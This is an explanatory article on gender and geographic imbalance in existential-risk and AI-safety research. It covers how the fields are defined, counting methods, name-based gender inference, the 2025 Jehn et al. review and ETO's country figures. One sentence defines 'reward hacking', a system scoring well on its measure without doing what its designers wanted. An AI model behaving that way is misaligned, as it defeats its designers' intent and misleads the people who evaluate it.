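# Gender and geographic imbalance in existential-risk and AI-safety research

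## Who belongs to the field and how representation is counted

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future, and of ways to prevent them. These events are the extreme end of global catastrophic risk (GCR), the risk of death or serious loss of well-being on a global scale. The usual topics are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. The two fields share people, funders and much of their history. Critics of both complain that a narrow group does the work, mostly men and mostly at institutions in the United States and Britain. How accurate this complaint is depends on who counts as a member of the field and what one counts to measure representation.

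### Two overlapping fields

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 volume by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into use. The Future of Humanity Institute (since closed) was founded at Oxford in 2005, followed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

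Deciding which publications belong to the field is harder than listing its centres. For *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020) built a bibliography by having 51 participants screen 10,001 abstracts. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 10 million deaths, and for an existential catastrophe at extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Under this rule, they would include a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone, but not one on the geological traces of a past impact. Participants still disagreed about what to include, so the team also measured how often they agreed. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule and included documents that contain "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", which misses relevant work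 that uses neither phrase.

There is no settled definition of AI safety either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad reading that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation. They also give evidence that many people in the field talk and act as though it mainly covered catastrophic risks from future systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement with more than 100 contributors, divides the technical work into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and society's resilience to failures and misuse. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a definition that is "broad by design". *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model to identify a narrower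 class of papers, whose boundary it describes as "inherently fuzzy".

How a study defines the field determines whose names end up in the data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two academic databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added influential preprints and the work that followed from them, and kept 383 papers after screening. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which is reliability engineering and has little to do with extinction. The definition may also affect the gender count. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, examined leading authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that women's share was almost twice as high on fairness, bias and ethics as on other topics. If AI safety follows the same pattern,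 a definition that includes fairness research will show a higher share of women than one that leaves it out.

The two fields overlap most in alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that concern into a set of engineering problems, such as "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its assigned measure without doing what its designers wanted.

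Effective altruism (EA), a movement to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, links existential-risk and AI-safety research socially and financially. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how people drawn to EA, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) merged into one community, sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at a technology company. On the financial side, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.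 Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. However, many AI safety researchers have no tie to EA, and most causes that EA supports are not AI, so a survey of EA members describes a related population, not the field itself.

### Work outside the journals

Neither field has a journal that covers its whole range, and much AI safety work never appears in one. It appears instead on the preprint server arXiv, the websites of AI companies, LessWrong (a discussion site of the "rationalist" community) and LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

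One reason researchers avoid the usual academic venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is long given how often new models arrive. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers passing the job to chatbots. Companies keep their best models closed, so many researchers who want to study those models go to work for the companies, whose lawyers and communications staff may then vet what they publish. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave three excuses for avoiding the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

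Any count that starts from an academic database therefore misses part of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out forum discussions and covers preprints only in part. A forum post may show only a username, with no country or first name. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, so a person can plausibly be influential there with few or no indexed publications. As a result, database counts describe academics better than company staff, non-profit staff and forum writers. It is impossible to tell whether these counts understate or overstate the share of women without also counting the people they miss.

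### Papers, authorships and people

"The share of women in the field" can refer to several different quantities. In a hypothetical field of two men and two women, one man writes six papers alone and the other writes one paper with both women. Women are half of the unique authors. They hold two of the nine authorships, or 22%, where an authorship is one person's appearance on one paper. One of the seven papers, or 14%, has a woman on it. Counting authorships gives more weight to people who publish more, while counting unique authors gives a student with one paper the same weight as a professor with fifty.

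Other counts are not based on publications. Staff lists include managers and engineers who may never publish, but they miss independent researchers. Applicant data cover people who want to enter the field, most of whom may not succeed. Community surveys cover people who identify with the movement and choose to answer, so a low share of women could mean that few members are women or that few of the women respond. Tint counted the 50 highest-ranked authors for each topic in a search engine, which is closer to measuring prominence than membership.

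### Dividing a paper among countries

Country counts require a further choice, because many papers have authors in more than one country. Suppose a paper has two authors in the United States, one in Britain and one in India. Whole counting gives each of the three countries one full credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit among them, and Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish several ways of dividing it.

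| Method | United States | Britain | India | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, equal weight per author | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal weight per country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First author only (if American) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If this paper were the entire literature, it would be true that 100% of papers have an American author, that the United States holds a third of the whole-count credits, and that it holds half of the credit when credit is divided by author. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out that national totals under whole counting add up to more than the number of papers in the world. It also reports the view that whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution. The ETO's *AI safety* page measures organisations' participation, crediting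 each with every article that has at least one of its authors.

Waltman and van Eck prefer dividing credit by author, or by listed address, because when nine authors come from one organisation and one from another, the first organisation has probably done more than half the work. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, found 32 distinct methods, and cites a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, about two thirds of which could have different results under another method. Many studies include no explanation for their choice of method.

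The country assigned to a paper is where the author's institution is, so a researcher who grew up in India and works at Oxford counts as British. Tint used affiliation because birthplace and nationality are much harder to find out, and because affiliation better shows where the work is done. Most people who study gender gaps use half as the benchmark, but geography has no obvious equivalent. Tint lists three rival benchmarks: equal shares for each region, shares that match population, and shares that reflect the number of universities. A field could look balanced on one and unbalanced on another.

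### Inferring gender from names

Publication databases do not record authors' gender, so most large studies guess it from first names. A common tool is gender-guesser, a free program that uses a hand-compiled list of names checked by native speakers. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher extracts the first name, removes accents, standardizes capitalization and looks the name up. The program returns one of six labels: female, male, mostly female, mostly male, androgynous (used about equally for both) or unknown (not on the list).

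Researchers then have to reduce six labels to categories they can count. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) merges "mostly female" with female and "mostly male" with male, and treats androgynous names and authors who give only initials as unknown. It uses a second name list along with gender-guesser, in a fixed order of precedence. Of the 17,772 authorships in its British dataset, 1,326 (7.46%) still had no label.

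Other tools estimate the probability that a name is male or female. Genderize.io, a commercial service, does this using more than a billion name records. Adding the author's country improves the estimate, since Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) trained its classifier on first name and country together. The classifier treats the first word of the author's full name as the given name, which is wrong when a record puts the family name first.

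Name-based guesses of gender are least informative for much of Asia. Wang and colleagues ran gender-guesser on the names of 4.5 million scientists and got a gender for around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese names. Three other tools they tried gave similar patterns. This is partly because the written characters of a Chinese name may indicate gender, but that information can be lost in Roman letters. Some studies drop East Asian names altogether, which excludes from the gender count many of the people whose scarcity a geographic count is meant to detect.

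Even gender labels assigned with confidence can be wrong. *Gender differences in scientific careers*, a 2021 bibliometric analysis, tested its method on authors of known gender and found errors in 2.4% of those it labelled male and 4.2% of those it labelled female. An older method, tested on the same people, was wrong for 12.3% of those it labelled female. In *On the lack of women researchers in the Middle East & North Africa*, El-Ouahi and Larivière (2022) report error rates of 6.1% for inferred men and 10.1% for inferred women.

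That asymmetry can arise even when a tool mislabels men and women at the same rate. If a group has 80 men and 20 women, and the tool mislabels 5% of each, it labels four men as women and one woman as a man. Four of the 23 people it labels as women (17%) are then men, while only one of the 77 it labels as men is a woman. In a field with few women, equal error rates therefore make the share of women look slightly larger than it is, here 23% instead of 20%.

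Unclassified names cause a different problem, and one can put limits on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 authors, and the software labels 560 as men, 240 as women and 200 as unknown. Most studies would divide 240 by the 800 labelled authors and report 30% women. If every unknown author is a man, the true share is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. If every one is a woman, it is 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. In general, with *W* authors labelled women, *U* unknown and *N* in all,

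*W*/*N* ≤ share of women ≤ (*W* + *U*)/*N*,

provided the labels that do exist are right. The gap between the limits is always the unclassified share, here 20 percentage points. In this example men are the majority wherever the truth lies, so that conclusion is safe, while the figure of 30% rests on the assumption that unknown authors resemble the labelled ones. For a group in which the tool labels only one name in ten, the limits lie 90 points apart and the count says almost nothing.

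None of these tools can identify non-binary people. "Androgynous" describes a name, so a non-binary author called Mary is recorded as a woman. A transgender author is also misclassified if the list assigns their name to a different gender. Tint used pronouns from authors' profiles and biographies instead of names, and had to record "unknown" only once in about 750 authors. This method is slow and works for prominent people who have a page about them. It also has gaps, since a database may fail to link a trans author's papers under an old name with those under a new one.

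### Where a gap can open

A count of authors includes only people who have already come through several stages, and very different histories can produce the same count. For example, two programmes might each admit 10% of applicants, whatever their gender. The first receives applications from 100 women and 200 men, admits 10 women and 20 men, and keeps them all. The second receives applications from 200 women and 200 men and admits 20 of each, but half the women then leave. Both end with 10 women and 20 men. Better advertising might help the first programme, but it would not stop women from leaving the second.

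| Stage | What happens | Evidence that would locate a gap there |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | People hear of the subject and find it worth pursuing | Surveys of men and women, or of people in different countries, with equal exposure to the ideas |
| Entry | Interested people apply or start work | Applicants compared with the pool in the feeder disciplines, such as computer science and philosophy |
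| Selection | Employers, funders and programmes choose | Acceptance rates for applicants with similar qualifications |
| Staying | People remain or leave | The same people followed for years, with their reasons for leaving |
| Publishing | Members turn work into credited papers | Papers per person among staff in similar jobs, and who receives authorship |
| Prominence | Some become widely cited, invited or senior | Citations, talks and promotions compared at similar levels of output |

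Each comparison needs the right denominator. If women make up 20% of a programme's intake, that figure cannot show bias in selection without the share of women among applicants, and even equal acceptance rates would not account for people who never applied. Counts by country can also miss migration. If someone leaves Nigeria and enters the field through a post in London, a count based on affiliation records only a gain for Britain. A study would need to record country of origin as well as affiliation to detect the move.

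Knowing the stage at which a gap appears does not explain it. For natural language processing, Tint suggests several possible causes: self-selection, an unwelcoming climate in some subfields, a shortage of role models, professors who favour students like themselves, and the pattern of company hiring and funding. Tint says that establishing the last of these would take more direct research. Testing a cause requires a comparison in which little besides the suspected factor changes, and random assignment is the cleanest way to get one. Wang and colleagues used it to study one kind of selection. They asked 750 Americans to choose six scholars for a publicity campaign, told a randomly chosen group what percentage of their picks were women, and told the rest about other traits. Everyone then picked a seventh scholar. The feedback on gender raised the share who chose a Western woman from 10.8% to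 21.1%. The share who chose a woman from China, South Korea or Thailand went from 8.2% to 10.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

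## A 2025 count of authors in global catastrophic risk research

In July 2025, Jehn and colleagues published the first full bibliometric review of existential-risk research, a statistical study of the field's publications, authors and citations. Before then, there was little systematic data to support complaints that a narrow group does this research. By the review's count, about 75% of authors are men, none of the ten most prolific authors is a woman, and authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications. The data were shaped by the review's main purpose, which is to map the field's topics, and the long article gives these figures only a few paragraphs.

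### How the team chose its documents

On 3 July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work similar in scope to the commercial Web of Science and Scopus. They looked for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had them, full texts, and found 3,437 documents. Many were unrelated to the field, because writers also use "existential risk" for a threat to one patient or one industry.

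To separate the relevant work from the rest, the team grouped documents by the references they share, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared reference adds less to the link between two papers if many papers cite it. One that appears 50 times in the dataset adds a fiftieth, while one that appears twice adds a half. The team then used VOSviewer, a standard program, to divide the resulting network into clusters. They dropped documents with no link to the main network, documents with only very weak links, and clusters of five documents or fewer.

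The nine authors did the rest of the sorting themselves. Each read the titles and abstracts in every cluster, and the group removed eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant. They dropped three more small clusters after closer reading. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, or 32% of what the search had found. One of the journal's referees pointed out in the public comments on the article by Jehn and colleagues that this stage relies on subjective judgement, so another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same result. The choice of clusters also determines which researchers are counted.

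All nine judges had worked or published in the field. Jehn and colleagues include two researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies food supply after a catastrophe, and three at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Both organisations also employ some of the prolific authors in the ranking. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported the research.

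### Authors by country

The largest contributions after the United States and Britain come from Germany, Australia and Canada. The vast majority of authors work in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states.

The article's text does not specify whether the 60% comes from whole or fractional counting. The review's own nine authors give addresses in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. For this paper, the American and British share would be 50% under whole counting and 67% under fractional counting with equal weight per author.

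The affiliation data are also imperfect. ALLFED's address is in Lafayette, Colorado, so a researcher who gives only that address counts as American wherever they live. OpenAlex mainly records universities, which makes its data on independent non-profits less reliable. Correcting these problems probably wouldn't eliminate the concentration, since the two countries have only about 5% of the world's population. But Jehn and colleagues do not compare the 60% with the two countries' share of research in general, or of climate science or philosophy, so it is hard to say whether, or by how much, the field is more concentrated than neighbouring ones.

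### Authors by gender

The team assigned gender with gender-guesser. The overall figure of 75% men hides wide differences between clusters.

| Cluster | Typical subjects | Gender balance reported |
|---|---|---|
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocks sunlight | About 85% men |
| Foundations | Definitions, ethics and history of existential risk | Quite skewed towards men |
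| Artificial intelligence | Extinction risk from AI, nearer-term harms, the moral status of AI | Quite skewed towards men |
| Risk management and mitigation | Interacting disasters, planning by companies and states | Quite skewed towards men |
| Climate change; governance; transhumanism; reasoning and risk | Extreme warming, international rules, human enhancement, bias in judging risk | Not close to parity |
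| Pandemics | COVID-19, diseases that spread from animals, public perception of risk | Close to parity |
| Emerging biotechnologies | Synthetic biology, bioengineering | Close to parity |

The two clusters nearest gender parity are also among those with the loosest ties to the field. Most of the pandemic papers use "existential risk" loosely to describe how dangerous pandemics are, rather than in Bostrom's sense. Several of the biotechnology papers discuss the technology's possible futures rather than catastrophe as such. The food-security researchers, by contrast, took their subject directly from the field's founding texts, and global catastrophe is their main concern. If this pattern holds more generally, people who specialise in catastrophic risk are more heavily male than people who only mention it, and a stricter definition of the field would put the male share above 75%. This is an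 inference from a few clusters, though, and the article has no separate count of specialists.

Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a first name may misrepresent a person's gender, but argue that "this is not a problem for the analysis" because they calculate only aggregate statistics. However, errors cancel out in aggregate only if they affect men and women equally, and aggregation does not correct for names the program cannot classify. The text gives no figure for unclassified names.

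If the 75% refers to authors with a gender label, men would be the majority even if every unlabelled author were a woman, as long as fewer than a third of all authors were unlabelled. If 10% were unlabelled, the true share of men would be between 67.5% and 77.5%. The conclusion that most authors are men is therefore fairly safe, though the exact share is uncertain.

The article does not make clear whether an author with ten papers counts once or ten times. This matters most in the food-security cluster, where a small group publishes most of the documents, so the 85% figure could largely reflect a few prolific men rather than the cluster as a whole. The article also pools more than two decades of papers into one gender figure, so it cannot show whether the imbalance is shrinking. Even yearly figures would need careful interpretation, because the pandemics cluster grew in 2020 while the others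 shrank or stood still. That could have raised the share of women in the field for a year without any change in recruitment elsewhere.

### The ten most prolific authors

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, of ALLFED, have published the most documents in the dataset. All of the top ten are men. If a quarter of the field's authors are women, ten authors picked at random would all be men about 6% of the time.

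Suppose someone filled the ten places by drawing authors at random from such a field. Each place would go to a man with probability 0.75, so the probability that all ten do is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056,

or about 6%. The average draw would include two or three women, and an all-male list would turn up about once in 18 tries. This is weak evidence that women are scarcer at the top than in the field as a whole. The result also moves with the starting figure: it is 11% if women are a fifth of authors, and 3% if they are 30%.

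The evidence is weaker still because many of the ten most prolific authors belong to the food-security cluster. Jehn and colleagues put the share at half in the draft they first submitted, but wrote only "many" in the published version. If five of the ten come from that cluster, which is 85% male, and five from the field at large, the probability that none of the ten is a woman rises to about 11%. The ten places are also not independent, because people who write papers together rise up the ranking together. The ten names may therefore reflect the make-up of only a few teams.

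Even if the probability were small, the reason would still be unclear. Totals build up over a career, and the field's output grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Anyone already writing in 2010 has had a long head start. If most of the early entrants were men, men would dominate the ranking even if women and men who started in the same year published at the same rate. But ten names are too few to rule out a serious disadvantage for women. If women had half of men's chance of reaching each place, the list would still include at least one woman about four times in five.

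*The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023), a forum post by the review's lead author, ranks authors by their number of papers in the bibliography that Shackelford and colleagues built with volunteer screeners. One of the 25 was a woman, which Jehn called "really, really unlikely to happen by chance". If women were half of the authors in that bibliography, a random draw of 25 would include at most one woman less than once in a million times. If they were a quarter, as in the later review, it would happen about 0.7% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the top ten, but the same caveats about teams and early entrants apply. The two rankings also overlap, with Baum and Denkenberger first and second in both, so they are not independent.

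One reader of the post, writing as Larks, argued that the method mostly reflected how people happen to format and tag research. Larks gave the example of Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, whose influential work on AI is largely outside academic journals. Another reader suggested that some people on the list publish many mediocre papers, and that men might be more likely to do this. Jehn replied that there seemed to be no evidence for that.

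In the discussion under FJehn's post, Gideon Futerman, who has also criticised the field's lack of diversity, answered the objection about missing people by counting staff on organisations' websites. Futerman did the counts quickly and warned that some might be wrong.

| Organisation, August 2023 | People counted | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI and biosecurity teams | 1 of 11 |
| Rethink Priorities | AI governance and existential security teams | 4 of 18 |
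| Future of Humanity Institute | Research staff | 2 of 12 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Research staff | 5 of 28 |

Together that makes 12 women among 69 people, or 17%. This is lower than the review's 25%, as expected if specialists are more heavily male than occasional authors, but the difference could be chance because the numbers are small. The share of women at the Cambridge centre also depends heavily on who is counted. Women were 12 of its 35 full-time staff but only 5 of its 28 researchers, and all seven staff who weren't researchers were women. When Futerman added former researchers, the count became 15 women out of 44, which implies that 10 of the 16 former researchers were women. Women may have left at a higher rate, or the centre may have hired more of them in earlier years, but a staff page isn't enough to tell which.

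The number of papers is a poor measure of importance. Jehn and colleagues added a paragraph on influence to their article after the second referee thought it a more relevant question than output. Using citations and OpenAlex's relevance score, they named Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord (who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk) and Milan Ćirković as the most influential researchers to date. All three are men, but three names drawn at random from a field that is 75% male would all be men 42% of the time.

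### Work missing from the count

Jehn and colleagues set out to study people who use the field's own terms, and they acknowledge that this excludes much relevant work. They give the example of a paper led by Jehn on seaweed as food after a nuclear war, which is not in the dataset because it mentions neither "global catastrophic risk" nor "existential risk". Research on nuclear winter, climate tipping points and the collapse of past societies is mostly missing too. The search can also miss papers that use the terms only in the body text, because OpenAlex lacks the full text of some papers.

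Adding this work could raise or lower the share of men. Detailed studies of particular pandemic measures often do not mention global catastrophe, and if their authors resemble those in the pandemics cluster, including them would bring in more women. Nuclear winter and asteroid research might do the opposite, at least among prominent authors. FJehn's list draws on a bibliography for which volunteers judged the relevance of papers themselves instead of searching for two phrases. Its top 25 includes the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon and the asteroid specialist David Morrison, all men at American institutions. These three are weak evidence about the less prolific authors in those subjects.

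The choice of phrases probably inflates the American and British share. Both phrases are in English, so the search is likely to miss a paper in Chinese or Spanish unless it has an English abstract. Both also came into use through Bostrom's work, much of it at Oxford. The search also misses researchers elsewhere who study the same dangers only under other names, such as "systemic risk" or "polycrisis" (several global crises that make each other worse). One group the review mentions as missing, at the University of Helsinki, studies shocks to the world's food supply. Including it would reduce the American and British share, but not the share of rich countries.

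The count also excludes forum posts and blogs. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt by Kirchner and others to collect AI alignment research from many kinds of sources, which found only a small fraction of it in standard academic outlets. If the people who post on the Alignment Forum resemble the authors in the review's AI cluster, adding them would raise the share of men, though the effect on the country figures is harder to guess.

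The method caused the largest omission, because roughly half of the documents the search found had no link to the main network. Some were irrelevant, some shared few references with the rest, and some had missing or faulty reference lists in OpenAlex. The team reviewed them by hand and described the relevant ones, but based the gender and country figures only on the clustered documents. Those left out included many books, a paper led by Jehn on food trade after a catastrophe, and a well-known 2021 critique by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that called for a more diverse field. Kemp also co-wrote the review.

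Most of the relevant documents left out this way belong by subject in the Foundations cluster, which is heavily male, so including them might raise the share of men slightly. Leaving them out probably makes the field look more American and British than it is. A philosopher in Nairobi or Jakarta who writes about human extinction but draws on a different literature is more likely to be missed than one who cites the usual Oxford and Cambridge authors. Small publishers may also supply OpenAlex with fewer reference lists. Nobody has measured the effect of either.

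### Causes suggested but not tested

Jehn and colleagues write that the gender gap likely has a combination of causes. They cite the scarcity of women in the fields that existential-risk research grew out of, such as philosophy and some of the sciences and engineering. They also cite biased professional networks, unequal access to opportunities, and stereotypes about who is an expert on technical and policy questions. Other causes they mention are the surplus of male authors in science generally, the difficulty of combining work with family life, and a lack of women in leading positions to serve as role models.

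They support these suggestions with studies of women in science in general. They cite no study that measured any of the causes among existential-risk researchers, and they test none of them on their own data. The explanations may well be right, since a field that recruits from male-dominated disciplines is likely to be male-dominated too, but they are still hypotheses. Some of them are also not really separate explanations. The surplus of male authors in science, for example, is the same kind of gap on a larger scale, and it needs explaining too.

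The review argues that researchers outside Britain and the United States find it difficult to enter the field because a few organisations dominate it and its conferences take place almost exclusively in those two countries. This is plausible, but the country figures would look the same if researchers from many countries had entered easily and then moved to Oxford or Berkeley.

Two referees' comments on the article by Jehn and colleagues are public, and neither referee challenged any of this. The first answered "absolutely" when asked whether the results were sufficient to support the interpretations and conclusions, and wanted to read more about how the field could improve its balance. The second objected to a different causal claim in the draft, which traced the field's heavy focus on AI to its origins. The referee called this potentially misleading because Bostrom's 2002 paper had only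 one paragraph on AI. Jehn and colleagues rewrote that passage, but their marked-up manuscript shows no change to the paragraph on the causes of the gender gap.

The differences between clusters partially test whether the gap comes from the parent disciplines. If the disciplines fully explained it, each cluster should have about the same share of women as the discipline its authors trained in. Near parity in the two clusters closest to the life sciences is consistent with this, provided those sciences have more women than the others. The explanation works less well for the food-security cluster, which draws on agriculture and nutrition as well as engineering but is the most male of all, at 85%. A single team hiring through its own contacts could also produce that share.

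Jehn and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could extend the analysis. They could usually identify an author's home discipline from earlier publications, then compare each cluster with the disciplines its authors came from, among people with careers of similar length. They could also check whether women who publish one paper on catastrophic risk go on to publish a second as often as men do. If so, the all-male top ten probably reflects who entered the field and when. If not, they could study what happens after the first paper.

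## Which countries publish AI safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, publishes the main country counts of AI safety papers. In its latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, 21% of papers have an author at an American institution and 4% have one at a British institution. At most about 25% of papers therefore have an author at an institution in either country, compared with about 60% of publications on global catastrophic risk. ETO's figure is lower partly because it defines its subject much more broadly. The figure is also an underestimate, because many papers in its database have no recorded country.

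### How ETO finds the papers

ETO defines AI safety as research on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use. This covers alignment, the monitoring of AI systems, unwanted bias, explainability (making a system's decisions understandable) and robustness to noisy or malicious data. The definition leaves out arguments about what fairness or ethics ought to mean, research agendas, and most work on privacy and public policy. For example, ETO would not count an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments, because the harm is too indirect.

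ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition to a large database, and the database's *Documentation* describes the steps. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as AI safety or not. Colleagues independently relabelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly searches for keywords and similar patterns, used them to roughly label thousands more articles, and trained a statistical model on those rough labels.

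When the team tested the model against human labels, 73.1% of the articles it selected were about AI safety, and it found 79.8% of the AI safety articles in the test. So for every 100 real safety papers, the model finds about 80 and wrongly includes about 29 others. These errors mostly offset each other in the total, which is about 9% too high. They leave the country shares unchanged only if the error rates are the same for every country, and ETO does not report error rates by country. The labelled articles also came partly from safety workshops, so the model may do worse on AI research in general, where safety papers are rarer.

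ETO ran the model on its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million articles, including preprints. It kept only articles with an English title or abstract, so a paper written in Chinese can count if it has an English abstract. ETO uses whole counting for the country figures, according to its *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the website that presents the results. It takes an organisation's country from a public registry where it can, so a paper from the London office of an American company may count as American.

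### The figures for 2019 to 2024

The first four columns of figures below come from ETO. "Most cited" means the top tenth of each year's articles by citations. The last column is the number of a country's most-cited articles divided by its total number of articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Share of most-cited articles | Its own articles that are among the most cited |
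|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% | 19% |

The United States has the most articles and the largest share of the most-cited ones, but an American paper is hardly more likely than a Chinese one to be among the most cited. American papers average 48 citations and Chinese papers 36, but China's output has grown much faster, so its papers are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. The last column avoids this problem by comparing papers only with others from the same year.

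India's output of AI safety papers has risen almost sixteenfold since 2019. If that growth was roughly steady, India published more of them than Britain in 2024, although its six-year total is still slightly lower. Indian papers average only 13 citations, partly because many are recent, but even among papers of the same age, they rarely rank in the most-cited tenth.

### Papers with no recorded country

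Under whole counting, national shares should add up to more than 100%, but those of ETO's top ten countries add up to only 57%. Tenth-placed Japan has 931 articles, less than 2% of the total, and no country outside the top ten has more. Reaching 100% would take a great many more countries.

A more likely explanation is that many articles have no country attached. Across the whole database, 21% of articles list no author, and 28% of the organisations have no country. ETO includes articles without a country in the total when it calculates shares, which lowers every country's percentage.

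The 21% figure for the United States is best read as a minimum, because the total includes articles with no known country. ETO's counts and percentages imply a total of about 56,000 articles. If, for illustration, countries outside the top ten hold a quarter of all country credits, and the average paper with a known country has authors in 1.2 countries, then only about 35,000 articles have a known country. Americans would be on a third of those, and the American and British share together would be between a third and 40%, well above 25%. The true figures depend on numbers ETO has not published.

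Missing country data also distorts the comparison between all articles and the most-cited ones. The top ten countries' shares add up to 74% of the most-cited articles, probably because databases hold better records of well-known papers. Better records alone would raise most countries' shares. The American share rises from 21% of all articles to 30% of the most-cited ones, and the Chinese share from 12% to 16%, so the ratio between them stays at about 1.8 to 1.

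### The fall from 40% to 21%

ETO has published these figures three times, and the American share has dropped each time. The earlier figures come from *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Years covered | Articles | United States | China | Europe | US share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% |
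| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | Not given | 30% |

The United States' share fell by 19 points, but this probably doesn't show a rapid decline in American dominance, because China's share stayed at 12% throughout and Europe's barely changed.

The total grew by about 15,000 articles between the 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 figures. The percentages imply about 1,500 more American articles, 1,800 more Chinese and 2,400 more European. That leaves more than 9,000 extra articles with no recorded author in any of these places. Other countries cannot plausibly account for so many, since India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have fewer than 6,000 articles in all of 2019–2024. Most of the 9,000 probably had no recorded country, so most of this ten-point fall is probably an artefact.

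The next drop, from 30% to 21%, has a different problem. The number of American articles also fell, from about 13,500 to 11,829, but it should have risen unless 2018 was an exceptional year. Moving the window forward by a year replaced 2018 with 2024, and American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019.

The data must have changed instead, and ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two large changes. ETO rebuilt its records of where authors work, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the database but also corrected errors, and some countries' counts fell. It also dropped Web of Science, a commercial source, which removed about 7% of publications. ETO found this loss fairly even across regions, so it probably had little effect on the shares. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the rebuilt records.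 If the American count had stayed at 13,500, the share would have been 24%, so revisions explain at least about three of the nine points. Allowing for steady American growth raises this to nearly five.

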